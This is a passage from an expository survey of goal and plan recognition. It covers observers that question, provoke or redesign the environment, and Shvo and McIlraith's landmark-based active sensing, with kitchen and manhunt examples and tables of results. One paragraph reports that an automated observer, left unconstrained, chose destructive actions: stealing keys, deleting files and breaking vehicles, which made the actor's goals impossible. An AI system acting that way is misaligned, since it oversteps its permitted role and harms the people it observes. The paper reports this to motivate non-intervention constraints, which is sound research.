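The three cost-based methods were the 2010 formula, mirroring, and Masters and Sardina's method that uses only the latest position. They settled at identical points on all 14 paths. Their R² was only 0.09 for one of the two targets, because they recognized it almost immediately on every path, while people's response times varied.

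The combined method stores known paths to each target. If the observed motion matches a stored path, that path scores 1. Otherwise, the method plans a route from the arm's current position to the nearest point on the stored path, and then the best route from there to the target. The path's score is the cost of the best direct route divided by the cost of this planned route. Each target gets the score of its highest-scoring path. When the paths to two targets overlap, both targets therefore stay likely for longer. If there is no stored path nearby, the method works almost like mirroring.

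Treger and Kaminka suggest that people built up a small library of curved paths during the experiment and fell back on efficiency when no path in it matched. The result with all 14 paths stored is evidence for the library but not for the combination, since they expect any library method would have done about as well. Leaving the observed path out of the library tests the combination better. In that test, the combined method settled on the right target sooner than an idealized library method did, but they don't report how well the library method alone matched the human times. The combined method's match with people was still statistically significant with only three paths stored.

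The evidence is still thin. Each R² is based on 14 average response times from one simple task, and Treger and Kaminka caution that they haven't tested the method on any other. The averages also combine each person's early and late trials. If people learned the paths as they went along, their early responses should look more like those of the cost-based methods. Comparing early and late trials could test this.

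## The passive observer, and systems that asked, provoked or redesigned

The people observing the robot arm could only watch and press a key. Nearly all the recognizers described so far are similarly limited, because they interpret the observations they receive but cannot influence what comes next. Zhang and colleagues criticise this in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, writing that all prior work implicitly assumes the observer is "a static agent and unable to change its state" to recognize goals better.

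In the kitchen example, suppose the only camera faces the kettle and records fill-kettle and boil-kettle. Every lowest-cost plan for tea or coffee contains these two actions in this order, so tea and coffee tie, whether the observer uses plan costs or the plan library. A better formula wouldn't break the tie, because the teabags and filters are in a cupboard that the camera doesn't cover. If the observer could turn the camera towards the cupboard after fill-kettle, it would see the actor fetch teabags or filters, unless the actor had already done so.

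In Zhang and colleagues' example, an actor crosses a grid to one of two goals, and the observer may place a single monitor that triggers if the actor passes it. A monitor on a cell that lies on the best route to both goals will very probably trigger, but the observer learns almost nothing from this. A monitor on a cell that leads to only one goal is informative even if it doesn't trigger, because that suggests the actor is heading for the other goal.

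### What passivity is not

The word "static" can be confused with its use in "static environment". Masters and Vered call an environment static if only the actor changes it, like a fixed maze, and dynamic if it can also change independently of the actor, like a real road network. A kitchen where a second person keeps moving the teabags is dynamic, whether the camera observing it is fixed to the wall or can turn.

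Keyhole recognition is an assumption about the actor, who behaves as it would if nobody were watching. Zhang and colleagues keep this assumption in their own system, where the observer moves around and the actor takes no notice. The two assumptions can therefore vary separately:

| | Actor takes no notice of the observer | Actor responds to the observer |
|---|---|---|
| **Passive observer** | A hidden camera that can't move | An actor holds up the coffee tin for a fixed camera |
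| **Active observer** | A hidden camera that can turn | The observer asks the actor what it is making |

Some definitions do combine them. Bisson's (2012) master's thesis, *La reconnaissance de plan des adversaires*, defines keyhole recognition as the case where actor and observer are in separate environments. The observer is like someone spying through a keyhole, unable to influence what happens on the other side of the door. Even under this definition, though, the observer could move to watch from a different place.

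### Where the criticism comes from

The criticism is Zhang and colleagues' own reading of the field. They mention Masters and Vered's survey immediately before making it, but the criticism doesn't appear in the survey. Masters and Vered identify 20 assumptions about the environment, the goals, the observations and the agents. For most of these, they also identify a default, usually the simplest option, which researchers seem to adopt when they don't specify anything else. A table shows which papers have relaxed which assumptions. One of its 17 columns is for a fallible observer, meaning one that makes mistakes in processing what it sees, but none is for an observer that can act.

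The survey also gives reasons to doubt the word "all". It covers only recognizers that use a domain model, but several of the active observers described below use plan libraries. It also includes an active observer, from Shvo and McIlraith's *Active Goal Recognition* (2020). Masters and Vered say this observer can intervene directly in the actor's world.

However, Masters and Vered's survey helps explain why passivity was so common. They found that researchers who introduce a new method tend to keep most of the default assumptions, and later papers relax them one or two at a time. Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method, for example, kept nearly all of them. Researchers are more likely to pay attention to a limitation once someone has stated it explicitly, so Masters and Vered advise them to look for assumptions missing from the survey's table. One missing assumption is that the observer cannot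 act.

Zhang and colleagues are less absolute elsewhere. They write in their abstract that prior work has "largely" treated the observer as passive, and they discuss three active observers from 2019 to 2021 in their review of related work, but they leave out earlier systems that questioned or provoked the actor. Others had also made the same complaint before them. Kautz noted in 1991 that a practical diagnostic system can't just take in information. In *Provoking Opponents to Facilitate the Recognition of their Intentions* (2011), Bisson, Kabanza and colleagues called traditional plan recognizers "completely passive" and objected that they leave all the initiative to the actor.

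### Asking the actor

The easiest way to find out whether somebody is making tea or coffee is to ask, and asking is normal when the actor and observer are cooperating. Bisson notes that in intended recognition, which researchers use for human-machine collaboration and language understanding, the observer can ask the actor to do something that makes its purpose clear.

Mirsky, Stern and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Plan Recognition*, turn such questions into a systematic procedure. Their main example is VirtualLabs, a program in which students run simulated chemistry experiments. In one exercise, a student has to find out which of four substances react with each other. The student can mix them in pairs or put all four in one flask, so an observer that has seen only the first two go into a flask can't tell which strategy the student is using. Students also explore and make mistakes, which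 adds many possibilities. After seven actions, PHATT produced an average of more than 11,000 explanations, which Mirsky and colleagues call hypotheses.

Mirsky and colleagues have the observer ask the student about one plan, which may still be incomplete, from a hypothesis. The observer uses the answer to discard hypotheses, then asks about another plan. Having the student describe the complete plan would take time and invite errors, and a "no" to a whole hypothesis would reveal very little.

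The observer has to be careful about what it discards. Suppose one hypothesis is that the actor is making tea with the kettle, in either a mug or a pot, and another is that the actor is making tea in a pot, with either the kettle or the microwave. The observer asks about the first, and the actor says yes. The observer shouldn't discard the second, because the actor may be making tea in a pot with the kettle. The rules are:

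- **After a yes**, keep every hypothesis containing a plan that could develop into the same complete plan as the one in the question.
- **After a no**, discard every hypothesis containing that plan or a more detailed version of it.

To choose a question, the observer estimates how much uncertainty would remain after each answer. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when one hypothesis is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. The best question has the lowest expected entropy:

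P(yes) · entropy after yes + P(no) · entropy after no.

The kitchen example shows how this differs from asking about the most probable plan. After fill-kettle and get-teabag, PHATT's three explanations were one tea (85.7 percent), coffee and tea (7.1 percent), and two teas (7.1 percent). Tea is the most probable plan, but it is in all three explanations, so the observer already knows the actor would say yes. Asking about coffee is more useful, even though the answer will probably be no, because it is expected to reduce the entropy from 0.73 bits to 0.36.

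Mirsky and colleagues compared several ways of choosing questions on 35 logs of students using VirtualLabs. Experts had labelled the correct hypothesis in each log, so the researchers could answer the questions from the labels without interrupting any students. The table gives the average number of hypotheses before the first question and the average number of questions needed to reduce the hypotheses as far as possible.

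| Actions observed | Hypotheses | Lowest expected entropy | Most probable plan | Random question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 363 | 13.4 | 14.7 | 24.0 |
| 7 | 11,759 | 18.3 | 18.9 | 27.8 |

Eighteen questions is a lot to ask about seven actions, but the entropy method has little room for improvement if the observer must find the exact hypothesis. A yes-or-no question can at best halve a set of equally likely hypotheses, so reducing 11,759 to one would take about 14 questions. The method's advantage over the others was statistically significant for the first five questions, which matters more in practice because an observer can seldom ask many.

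In VirtualLabs, the questioning usually ended with a single hypothesis. In a second, artificial domain, about 30 percent of the hypotheses remained no matter how many questions the observer asked, which Mirsky and colleagues attribute to ambiguity in the domain.

The kitchen example also shows a gap in the method. If the actor isn't making coffee, two hypotheses remain: one tea and two teas. An actor making one tea would truthfully say yes when asked about either plan in the two-tea hypothesis, so the observer never discards that hypothesis. Mirsky and colleagues' proof that every hypothesis left at the end can develop into the correct one overlooks the case where two plans in a hypothesis both match the same real plan. Asking "how many cups?" would settle the matter, but the method doesn't include that kind of question.

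### Asking only when waiting would take too long

Mirsky and colleagues' method determines what to ask. Fagundes, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2014), in *Dealing with Ambiguity in Plan Recognition under Time Constraints*, address the question of when to ask. They assume that the observer wants to respond to the actor's plan and has a deadline for doing so. Their program, an extension of SBR, asks only if both of these conditions hold:

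1. The observer doesn't expect to identify the plan before the deadline.
2. No hypothesis is likely enough to act on.

The program learns both estimates from experience. Each time it identifies a plan, it records how many time steps passed between each earlier observation and the identification. If it observed a footballer's position at step 34 and identified the plan at step 50, it records 16. It keeps a running average for each combination of observation and plan step. It also counts how often the actor has chosen each plan in similar circumstances. If the actor chose one plan 20 times and another 5 times, it estimates their probabilities as 0.8 and 0.2.

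Suppose a kitchen assistant has to start warming milk within two actions if the actor is making coffee. After fill-kettle, the assistant has usually needed three more actions to tell the drinks apart, so it predicts that it will miss the deadline if it waits. With a threshold of 80 percent, it assumes tea without asking if the actor has chosen tea on 18 of the last 20 occasions, but asks if the actor has chosen tea on only 12 of them.

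Fagundes and colleagues tested the two estimates on simulated observations from a small football library. For one observation, the expected recognition time fluctuated over the first six updates and then settled at about 21 steps. They didn't test whether the observer asked at the right times, or whether asking led to better responses. The running average also gives old and new episodes equal weight, so the program would adjust slowly if a tea drinker switched to coffee. They plan to give older observations less weight.

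### Provoking an opponent

An opponent in a strategy game has no reason to answer questions truthfully, but its reactions may still reveal its plans. Bisson and colleagues designed an observer that provokes such reactions. In the kitchen, the observer could take the filters out of the cupboard. An actor who wanted coffee would start looking for them, while an actor who wanted tea would carry on.

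The program builds its hypotheses in much the same way as PHATT but represents each plan as a finite-state machine, a diagram of states with transitions between them. The actor performs actions in a state and moves to another state when a particular event occurs. Some of these events are ones that the observer can cause. The program chooses among them as follows:

1. For each event it could cause, it simulates how the actor would react under each hypothesis.
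2. It calculates the entropy of the hypotheses that would remain after each reaction, and averages the results.
3. It selects the event with the largest expected reduction in entropy.
4. If the current uncertainty and the expected reduction both exceed set thresholds, a planner works out how to cause the event. Otherwise, the observer waits.

In tests on 500 scenarios from an artificial domain, each opponent pursued two of five behaviours that began in very similar ways. This program assigned the correct goal an average probability of 0.946, compared with 0.762 for PHATT. However, the two programs also represented plans differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of provocation.

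Bisson's thesis gives a cleaner comparison by running the same recognizer, now called PROBE, with and without provocation. The table shows its F1 score at the end of the scenario and how much of the scenario had passed before it settled on the correct goal. Each row covers 500 scenarios.

| Plans pursued at once | F1, without → with provocation | Scenario passed before settling, without → with |
|---|---|---|
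| 1 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 28.7% → 16.1% |
| 2 | 0.45 → 0.78 | 69.9% → 55.3% |
| 3 | 0.35 → 0.52 | 89.8% → 77.6% |
| 4 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 96.6% → 89.3% |

Provocation helped considerably when the opponent had one or two plans. With four, PROBE settled slightly earlier but its F1 score didn't improve.

Provocation can also mislead the observer. With two plans, provocation made the correct goal slightly less probable for roughly the first third of the scenario. Bisson explains that some provocations increased the probability of wrong hypotheses. This also lowers entropy, because entropy measures how confident the observer is, not whether it is right. The program considers only the opponent's immediate reaction. Bisson and colleagues also warn that provoking an opponent may make the observer vulnerable.

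The simulated opponents always chose a reaction from the observer's library. A human player might recognize the provocation and ignore it, or fake a reaction. The results therefore show how well provocation works when the observer already knows how its opponent will respond, a condition that is hard to meet in a game against people.

Players of these games also gather information without provoking anyone. Each unit sees only the area around it, so, according to Bisson, players must keep sending scouts into enemy territory to stay up to date. PROBE chooses provocations but doesn't direct scouts, and Bisson leaves partial visibility to future work.

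### Changing the environment beforehand

Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas introduced goal recognition design in 2014, in which a designer changes the environment before the actor arrives so that the actor has to reveal its goal sooner. They measure how hard a goal is to recognize by worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of actions an actor can take on a lowest-cost plan while more than one goal is still possible. The designer tries to reduce this number without making any goal unreachable.

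In the kitchen, worst-case distinctiveness is 2, because an actor making either drink can fill and boil the kettle before fetching anything. In the original version of the problem, the designer can only remove actions, which doesn't help here. Removing fill-kettle would make recognition harder, since tea and coffee would then share the three jug steps. With a machine that couldn't be filled with water until it contained a teabag or a filter, the actor's first action would reveal the drink. Worst-case distinctiveness would fall to 0, and neither drink would take more steps than before.

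Mirsky, Stern and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Recognition Design*, apply the idea to plan libraries, where the designer removes rules instead of actions. In their football example, a player defends by running and then blocking. The player can attack by running and kicking in either order, or by blocking and then kicking. If the player runs first, the observer can't tell whether the goal is defence or attack. The designer solves this by removing the rule for attacking with a run, so that defence always starts with a run and attack with a block.

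They also define a measure for plan recognition, the number of actions the observer may need to see before it knows the whole plan. This number is never smaller than the number needed to identify the goal. The two were always equal in two of the three domains they tested, so a designer could work on the easier problem of recognizing goals in those domains. Their search tries removing one rule, then two, and so on. Removing just one usually gave results close or equal to the best possible.

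Later work by Keren and others extended goal recognition design to suboptimal actors, hidden actions and actions with uncertain results. Shvo and McIlraith also mention a version in which the designer chooses where to place sensors. In the kitchen, that would mean mounting the camera opposite the cupboard before the actor arrives. Once the actor enters, the observer is passive again, so the designer can no longer fix a problem they didn't anticipate.

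### Changing the environment while the actor moves

*Active Goal Recognition Design* (Gall, Ruml and Keren, 2021) lets the observer intervene during recognition. In the paper's example, a toddler runs towards a sandpit and a dangerously tall slide that lie in the same direction. A playground designer could have built a wall between the two. Without one, the caregiver can step into the middle of the path, so that the child has to go left or right and reveal where she is heading.

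The actor and observer take turns, and each sees the other's actions immediately. The actor always follows a lowest-cost plan and does not consider the observer's future moves. The observer may block some of these plans but must leave at least one for each goal the actor could still be pursuing, so it never makes a goal more costly to reach.

Gall and colleagues argue that worst-case distinctiveness is a poor guide in this setting because it doesn't change when an intervention makes one goal easier to recognize but leaves the hardest case the same. The average number of actions before recognition reflects such improvements, but not how much time the observer has left to respond. They therefore also measure the share of the plan that the actor has completed when its goal becomes clear.

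In one example, the observer can make either of two goals, one three actions away and the other four, recognizable one action earlier on average. Intervening reduces the share of the plan completed before the goal is recognized from 2/3 to 1/3 for the nearer goal and from 1/2 to 1/4 for the farther one. The observer should deal with the nearer goal first, because it may not have time for both.

The same calculation applies to the kitchen example. If all the lowest-cost plans for a drink are equally likely, an actor making tea reveals its goal after an average of two of the four actions, or half the plan. An actor making coffee reveals it after an average of one third of the plan. If the observer stands in front of the kettle until the actor has fetched something, the first action reveals the goal, after a quarter of the plan for tea or a fifth for coffee. Either drink still takes the same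 number of steps.

The observer chooses an intervention by searching a tree of possible futures. At its own turns it picks the intervention with the best expected result, and at the actor's turns it averages over the actor's possible actions. The probability of an action under a given goal is the fraction of the remaining optimal plans for that goal that begin with it. The observer must also allow for its own travel time. If the actor will enter a corridor before the observer can block the entrance, the observer should go straight to a later junction.

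The search finds the best intervention, but its running time grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. Gall and colleagues measured this on small grids and kept only problems where an intervention could make a difference. They didn't report how much earlier the observer recognized goals. They suggest approximate search methods might make larger problems practical.

These systems contradict the claim that all earlier observers were passive. It is more accurate to say that, during recognition, the observers described so far learn more by questioning the actor, provoking a reaction or restricting the actor's choices, but do not choose where to point their sensors. Shvo and McIlraith make a similar point about the work on querying and provocation, then give their own observer the ability to plan what it senses. Zhang and colleagues' observer moves according to its beliefs about where the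 actor is.

### Why an observer might stay passive

Bisson points out that offline recognition is necessarily passive because the scenario is already over. An investigator with last month's network logs can't question the intruder or get data from a sensor that wasn't installed at the time. The observer must also be passive during live events if the cameras are fixed and nobody can speak to the actor.

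An observer that acts may disturb the actor. Mirsky and colleagues note that questions can disrupt a student's learning. Fagundes and colleagues add that people may answer slowly, or ignore requests that are too frequent, intrusive or based on wrong information, and that enemies may exploit messages sent in hostile surroundings. Bisson gives the example of a smart home for people with Alzheimer's disease, where the observer avoids interacting directly with the patient to encourage independence. Provoking the patient, for instance by repeatedly hiding the coffee filters, would do harm there.

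Passive observation also makes the evidence easier to interpret. To interpret an actor fetching a teabag unprompted, the observer needs to know only how people make tea, but if the actor was provoked, the observer must also know how people who want tea or coffee respond to that provocation. If the observer's model of those responses is wrong, the observer can be confidently wrong, as some of Bisson's results show.

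Acting also requires more computation, because the observer must not only interpret what has happened but also predict what it would learn from each possible action, and sometimes from long sequences of them. That effort is wasted if the ambiguity is about to disappear anyway. In the kitchen, an observer that can see the cupboard will usually learn within a few actions which drink the actor wants, so it has little reason to interrupt unless it needs the answer sooner.

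Active observers also depend on passive methods. Mirsky and colleagues used PHATT to generate the hypotheses that their questions eliminate, Bisson and colleagues adapted PHATT's method, and Fagundes and colleagues extended SBR. If the underlying recognizer's hypotheses don't include the correct one, better questions won't recover it.

Most of these reasons concern observers that can't act or would disturb the actor by acting. They are much weaker when the observer can turn a camera without anyone noticing. The main drawback then is that the observer has to decide where to point the camera, and will miss whatever happens at the kettle while it points elsewhere.

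## How Shvo and McIlraith's observer plans its own sensing

Shvo and McIlraith treat deciding where to point a camera as a planning problem and use a planner to solve it. Their observer has world-changing actions, such as crossing a room or opening a tin, and sensing actions, which reveal whether a fact is true without changing the world. Zhang and colleagues credit Shvo and McIlraith as the first to formalize active goal recognition.

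Their running example is a manhunt. A terrorist has attacked the centre of a city and wants to leave by plane, train or bus. The police can set up only one roadblock, so they need to know the terrorist's destination before choosing where to put it. They have fixed cameras and a drone. The drone has to be at the zoo to check whether the terrorist is there, so the police have to plan to fly it there first.

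Suppose the kitchen's fixed camera still faces the kettle, but the observer also has a small robot that can drive to the cupboard, open the tea tin and count the bags. The observer has the count from before the actor arrived, so a missing bag means that teabag-in is true.

### The observer's plan and the evidence it produces

Shvo and McIlraith write an active goal recognition problem as ⟨Σ, I, 𝒢, τ⟩:

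- Σ contains the facts, the actor's actions, and the observer's world-changing and sensing actions.
- I describes the initial state twice, once from the actor's point of view and once from the observer's. The actor normally knows everything that matters to its goal.
- 𝒢 is the set of candidate goals.
- τ is the observer's plan.

The plan τ is conditional, so its later steps can depend on what the observer has sensed. A designer can write it in advance, or a program can generate it while the actor is at work.

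Each observation pairs an action with any facts that the observer saw to be true or false just afterwards. Either part can be empty. When the camera records boil-kettle, the pair has an action and no facts. When the robot finds a bag missing, the pair has the fact teabag-in and no action. Once the observer has carried out τ, it has an ordinary sequence of observations, which an ordinary recognizer can interpret without modification. In the formal definition, the recognizer is Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 filter, which considers only optimal plans.

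### Tests, refutation and confirmation

A simple test is a pair ⟨C, ω⟩, where ω is a sensing action and C lists the conditions that must hold beforehand. For the tea tin, ω is counting the bags, and C requires the robot to be at the cupboard with the tin open. A complex test combines several simple ones, with world-changing actions in between to set up the conditions. McIlraith and Raymond Reiter developed these ideas in 1992 for testing hypotheses in general.

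The outcome of a test is the fact that the observer finds to be true or false. It can bear on a candidate goal in two ways:

- **Refutation.** The outcome refutes a goal if no plan for that goal, however wasteful, fits the earlier observations followed by the outcome.
- **Confirmation.** The outcome confirms a goal if at least one optimal plan for it fits them.

The observer eliminates every goal that the outcome refutes or fails to confirm. "Confirm" is weaker here than in everyday use, because one outcome can confirm several goals. If the robot first finds a full kettle, this confirms both tea and coffee. It doesn't refute noodles, which an actor can also make with the kettle, but the observer eliminates them anyway because the optimal plan for noodles uses the microwave.

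Like the 2009 filter, the observer still fails to recognize the goal of an actor who makes tea with the jug. Shvo and McIlraith acknowledge that their definitions rely on an accurate domain model, correct observations and an actor that always follows optimal plans.

A negative outcome often does not eliminate any goal. If no teabag is missing, the actor may be about to fetch one, so an optimal plan for tea still fits that outcome. The same outcome eliminates tea only after the actor has poured, because every optimal plan for tea puts the bag in before pouring.

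Zhang and colleagues note that Shvo and McIlraith's formulation has no probabilities. A probabilistic observer could learn more from the same look. Suppose the actor has just boiled the kettle. If it wants tea, it is equally likely to be following any of the three optimal plans, and in two of them it would already have taken a bag. An untouched tin is therefore three times as likely if the actor wants coffee as if it wants tea. If the two goals were equally likely before the look, seeing the tin untouched raises the probability of coffee from 50 to 75 percent.

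### Choosing a test with landmarks

The algorithm generates a short plan around a single test, carries it out and runs the recognizer:

1. It finds the fact landmarks of each candidate goal.
2. It keeps the landmarks that the fewest goals share, using Pereira and colleagues' measure of uniqueness.
3. For each of these landmarks, it gives the observer an artificial action. The action requires the landmark to be true, and its only effect is a new fact called done.
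4. It deletes any of the observer's actions that might interfere with the actor.
5. It asks a conditional planner for a plan that makes done true.
6. The observer carries out the plan, and the recognizer receives the result along with everything seen so far.

The planner can use an artificial action only if the observer knows that the landmark holds. Its plan must therefore include a sensing action that could reveal this, and any steps the observer must take first. For online recognition, the observer repeats the procedure after each observation of the actor, but extracts the landmarks only once.

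These are the kitchen's fact landmarks, leaving out the finished drinks and noodles:

| Fact | Landmark for |
|---|---|
| teabag-in | tea |
| filter-in, grounds-in | coffee |
| noodles-in | noodles |
| hot-cupful | tea, coffee |

Hot-cupful drops out at step 2 because two goals share it. Suppose the camera has recorded fill-kettle and boil-kettle, which leaves tea and coffee tied. If the planner aims for teabag-in, the observer's plan is:

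```
go-to-cupboard
open-tin
count-teabags
   one missing    →  done
   none missing   →  done not reached
```

If a bag is missing, the recognizer eliminates coffee and only tea is left. If none is missing, both remain possible and the observer has to try again later. Planning researchers call such a plan weak, because it achieves its aim under some outcomes but not all. A strong plan achieves it under every outcome. No plan to check the tin is strong, because the observer can't control whether the actor has taken a bag.

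In the manhunt, the library is a landmark for the airport but not for either station. The planner sends the drone to the library, the drone finds the terrorist there, and the recognizer keeps only the airport as a possible goal. The police can then put their roadblock at the zoo, which is further along the route to the airport.

Step 2 relies on a shortcut called weak elimination. Finding a fact that is a landmark for at least one goal weakly eliminates every goal for which it isn't a landmark. The shortcut avoids searching through optimal plans, but it can be wrong, because a plan may make a fact true even if that fact isn't a landmark for its goal. Suppose making noodles took four steps with either the microwave or the kettle. Finding hot water would then weakly eliminate noodles, although one optimal plan for making them involves boiling the kettle.

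The algorithm uses weak elimination only to choose a test, and the recognizer determines which goals to discard. Ramírez and Geffner's filter would keep noodles as a possible goal in this example, so the mistake would only make the test less useful than expected. A recognizer that also prunes goals by their landmarks, like the one in Shvo and McIlraith's main experiment, could discard the true goal.

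An observer that prefers unshared landmarks also ignores how likely a test is to succeed. With 20 equally likely goals, a test for a landmark that only one goal has can succeed at most one time in 20. A test for a landmark that ten goals share could succeed half the time and would then halve the list of possible goals. Shvo and McIlraith suggest attaching probabilities to the goals so that the observer can choose the test with the largest expected information gain, as Mirsky and colleagues did with questions. They also suggest testing first for the landmarks that the actor should reach first. Without that order, the robot might look for coffee grounds before the actor could have put in a filter.

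Their experiments used PO-PRP, a conditional planner that Muise, Belle and McIlraith (2014) describe in *Computing Contingent Plans via Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning*. It replaces each fact with two others, one for the observer knowing that the fact is true and one for the observer knowing that it is false. Sensing then becomes an action with two possible results, and the plan covers both.

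PO-PRP assumes that only the plan's own actions change the world, and that a fact stays known once the observer has sensed it. Neither assumption is safe when the actor being observed is also changing the world. After the observer sees an untouched tin once, the planner would keep treating it as untouched, though the actor could take a bag from it a moment later. Replanning after each observation limits the errors this causes.

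### Why the aim has to concern knowledge

The observer's goal is to know which goal the actor is pursuing. Such a goal is called epistemic because it describes the observer's own knowledge, whereas an ordinary planning goal describes a state of the world, such as tea-ready. The observer can also aim just to rule out a goal, without identifying the actual one. The police may only want to know that the terrorist isn't heading for the airport, and an assistant that wants to fetch milk needs only to rule out noodles as the actor's goal.

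*Diagnostic Problem Solving via Planning with Ontic and Epistemic Goals*, by Baier, Mombourquette and McIlraith (2014), shows that a plan can achieve a goal about the world without achieving a related goal about knowledge. If someone changes the batteries in a dead flashlight and it works again, they have achieved the goal of a working flashlight. But reassembling the flashlight may also have tightened a loose connection, so they still don't know whether the old batteries were dead. Baier and colleagues translate goals about knowledge into conditional planning problems that existing planners can solve.

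That translation doesn't fully solve the problem for goal recognition. Knowing that the actor wants tea is different from knowing that the tea is ready, and an observer that aims for the second can succeed by making the tea itself. In Shvo and McIlraith's example, the police could settle the question by commandeering a helicopter and flying the terrorist to the airport. They therefore use *done* as a practical substitute, and the observer is meant to reach it by sensing a landmark, not by bringing one about.

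Actors can have epistemic goals too. In *Epistemic Plan Recognition*, Shvo, Klassen and colleagues (2020) describe a guest who hides a cake in a bag so that her friend won't know she has brought it to the party. To recognize that goal, the observer has to reason about what the guest believes her friend will believe.

### What the observer may not touch

When a planner can use any action, the surest way to rule out a goal may be to make it impossible. If the robot throws away the teabags and the coffee filters, the observer can be certain that the actor won't make tea or coffee.

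Shvo and McIlraith prevent this with a rule of non-intervention. The observer's plan must preserve every plan by which the actor could achieve any candidate goal. To enforce the rule, the algorithm deletes every observer action that makes a landmark of any candidate goal true or false. The robot can't throw away the teabags, because every plan for tea needs them. It can't boil the kettle for the actor either, since hot water is a landmark for both drinks. Gall and colleagues' rule is looser, because their observer may block some plans as long as no goal becomes more costly. Shvo and McIlraith accept that such obstacles can be useful, but say their own filter restricts the observer as much as possible.

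However, the filter is too permissive in one respect. The rule is supposed to protect every plan, but the filter protects only what all plans for a goal need. Kettle-full isn't a landmark for any goal, since an actor can always heat water in the microwave. An action that empties the kettle would therefore pass the filter, even though it would spoil the plan of an actor who had just filled it.

Shvo and McIlraith tested the observer without the filter by giving it destructive actions in three domains. It could change the locks and steal the keys in a grid whose doors need keys, shut down servers and delete files in a computer network, and break the vehicles in a delivery domain. Whenever it could, PO-PRP produced strong plans that made goals unachievable instead of weak plans that relied on sensing, since sensing may reveal nothing while stealing a key always works. The experiment made this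 result likely, because the destructive actions themselves made "done" true. It still shows why a designer can't rely on the planner to avoid intervening.

Even if the observer preserves the actor's plans, an actor who notices a robot counting teabags may behave differently. Shvo and McIlraith suggest further constraints to keep the observer's activity hidden and everyone safe, but they did not test them.

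### The cost of planning to sense

Rintanen (2004) explains in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* why planning is harder for an observer that doesn't know the state of the world. With *n* facts that can each be true or false, there are 2ⁿ possible states. An observer that can't tell some of them apart has to plan for a set of states at once, and there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ such sets. Three facts give 8 states and 256 sets. The small kitchen has 13 facts, which give 8,192 states and a number of sets that is 2,467 digits long.

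Shvo and McIlraith use Rintanen's results to state that deciding whether the observer has a suitable plan is 2-EXPTIME-complete. A program can solve any problem in the class 2-EXPTIME in doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Complete problems are the hardest in the class, so no algorithm can avoid such growth in every case.

The theorem seems to describe a more general problem than Shvo and McIlraith's. Rintanen needs actions with unpredictable effects to prove the 2-EXPTIME result. He proves that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete when every action has a fixed effect in a given state, as in their definitions. A program can then solve it using memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, but the worst cases are still far from practical to solve.

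Many problems are much easier than the worst case. In Shvo and McIlraith's experiments, PO-PRP never took more than three seconds to produce an observer plan, but they describe those planning problems as rather simple. In one of Muise and colleagues' tests of PO-PRP, it had to plan how to find coloured balls in a maze and put each in the right bin. Over three problems of increasing difficulty, its planning time rose from 0.02 seconds to 0.67 and then to 171. The plan for the third problem contained 671,988 actions and sensing steps because it had to cover every combination of places and colours. PO-PRP ran out of memory on a still harder problem.

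### Recognition in seven domains

Shvo and McIlraith compared an active and a passive observer in seven domains, with 15 problems in each. Every actor followed an optimal plan. Both observers received the actor's actions one at a time, and the active observer could also carry out a test at each step. The main results come from a recognizer that combines goal mirroring with landmarks. Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method also worked but took tens or hundreds of seconds on the larger problems.

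Convergence here is the share of observations remaining when the recognizer settles on the true goal. The times below are averages for one round, which includes planning a test if the observer is active.

| Domain | What the active observer can check | Convergence, passive → active | Seconds, passive → active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection | Server logs | 66.3% → 79.4% | 0.47 → 1.72 |
| Grid with keys | Whether keys are missing | 40.2% → 51.7% | 0.62 → 2.1 |
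| Logistics | Warehouse logs, control towers | 48.3% → 61.4% | 0.43 → 2.9 |
| Manhunt | Places the drone can reach | 84.8% → 90.3% | 1.3 → 4.2 |
| Depots | Warehouse logs | 37.8% → 52.4% | 1.2 → 3.1 |
| Dock-worker robots | Warehouse logs | 44.1% → 65.9% | 0.98 → 4.6 |
| Air travel | Control towers | 62.7% → 73.2% | 1.27 → 3.8 |

The active observer settled on an answer earlier in every domain, but needed between one and four extra seconds of computing per round. The number of observations it saved depended on the length of the plan. It saved about eight on the dock-worker sequences, which averaged almost 39 observations, and less than half an observation on the manhunt sequences, which averaged only about seven.

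In the grid, after a fifth of the observations, the active observer had 10 percent of the wrong goals left to eliminate, compared with 80 percent for the passive observer. With an average of 7.5 candidate goals, that leaves fewer than one wrong goal for the active observer and about five for the passive one. Convergence improved much less, presumably because one remaining wrong goal is enough to delay it.

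In another experiment, run in the grid, logistics and manhunt domains, the researchers stopped the normal observations while more than one goal was still possible. The passive observer stayed undecided, but the active observer kept testing and eventually identified the true goal. An observer in the kitchen could likewise use its robot to keep testing if its kettle camera failed.

### Simulated outcomes and free travel

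The program, rather than a sensor or simulated actor, determined the outcomes of these tests. It chose a positive or negative outcome at random if the tested landmark belonged to the true goal, and always chose a negative one otherwise. The robot in the kitchen could therefore find a teabag missing before the actor had taken one.

This procedure favours the active observer. When a landmark belongs to only one goal, a positive outcome for it always points to the true goal, and can arrive earlier than any real sensor could supply it. The procedure also removes misleading results, such as finding the terrorist at the library on the way to the bus station. It largely guarantees success when the normal observations stop, because an observer that keeps testing a landmark of the true goal will eventually draw a positive outcome.

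The active observer also had more information than the passive one in this comparison. Active sensing is meant to provide that information, but as a result the experiment doesn't show how much the landmark method contributed. It would have been useful to include a third observer that chose its tests at random.

The experiment also treated the observer's actions as instantaneous, so the drone could cross the city and the robot could open the tin before the actor took another step. Shvo and McIlraith point out that recognition may not come earlier once the time these actions take is counted. In the manhunt, a drone flight as long as one of the terrorist's moves would more than cancel the average gain, though the dock-worker result leaves more room for delay.

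Gall and colleagues' two main criticisms are that the observer neglects time and that it always chooses the test that separates the most goals, even when a different test is its last chance to recognize some goal before the actor achieves it. For example, making noodles takes only three steps, so an actor could finish while the robot is still counting teabags. To choose the more urgent test, the observer would need to estimate how far the actor has progressed since it was last seen, but the landmark method records only which landmarks the actor has already reached.

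## How observers act on beliefs about what they cannot see

To estimate how far an actor has progressed since it was last seen, an observer needs a probability for each goal and each state the actor might be in. It also needs a way to decide which observations are worth making. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard mathematical model for such problems.

### Decisions without a full view

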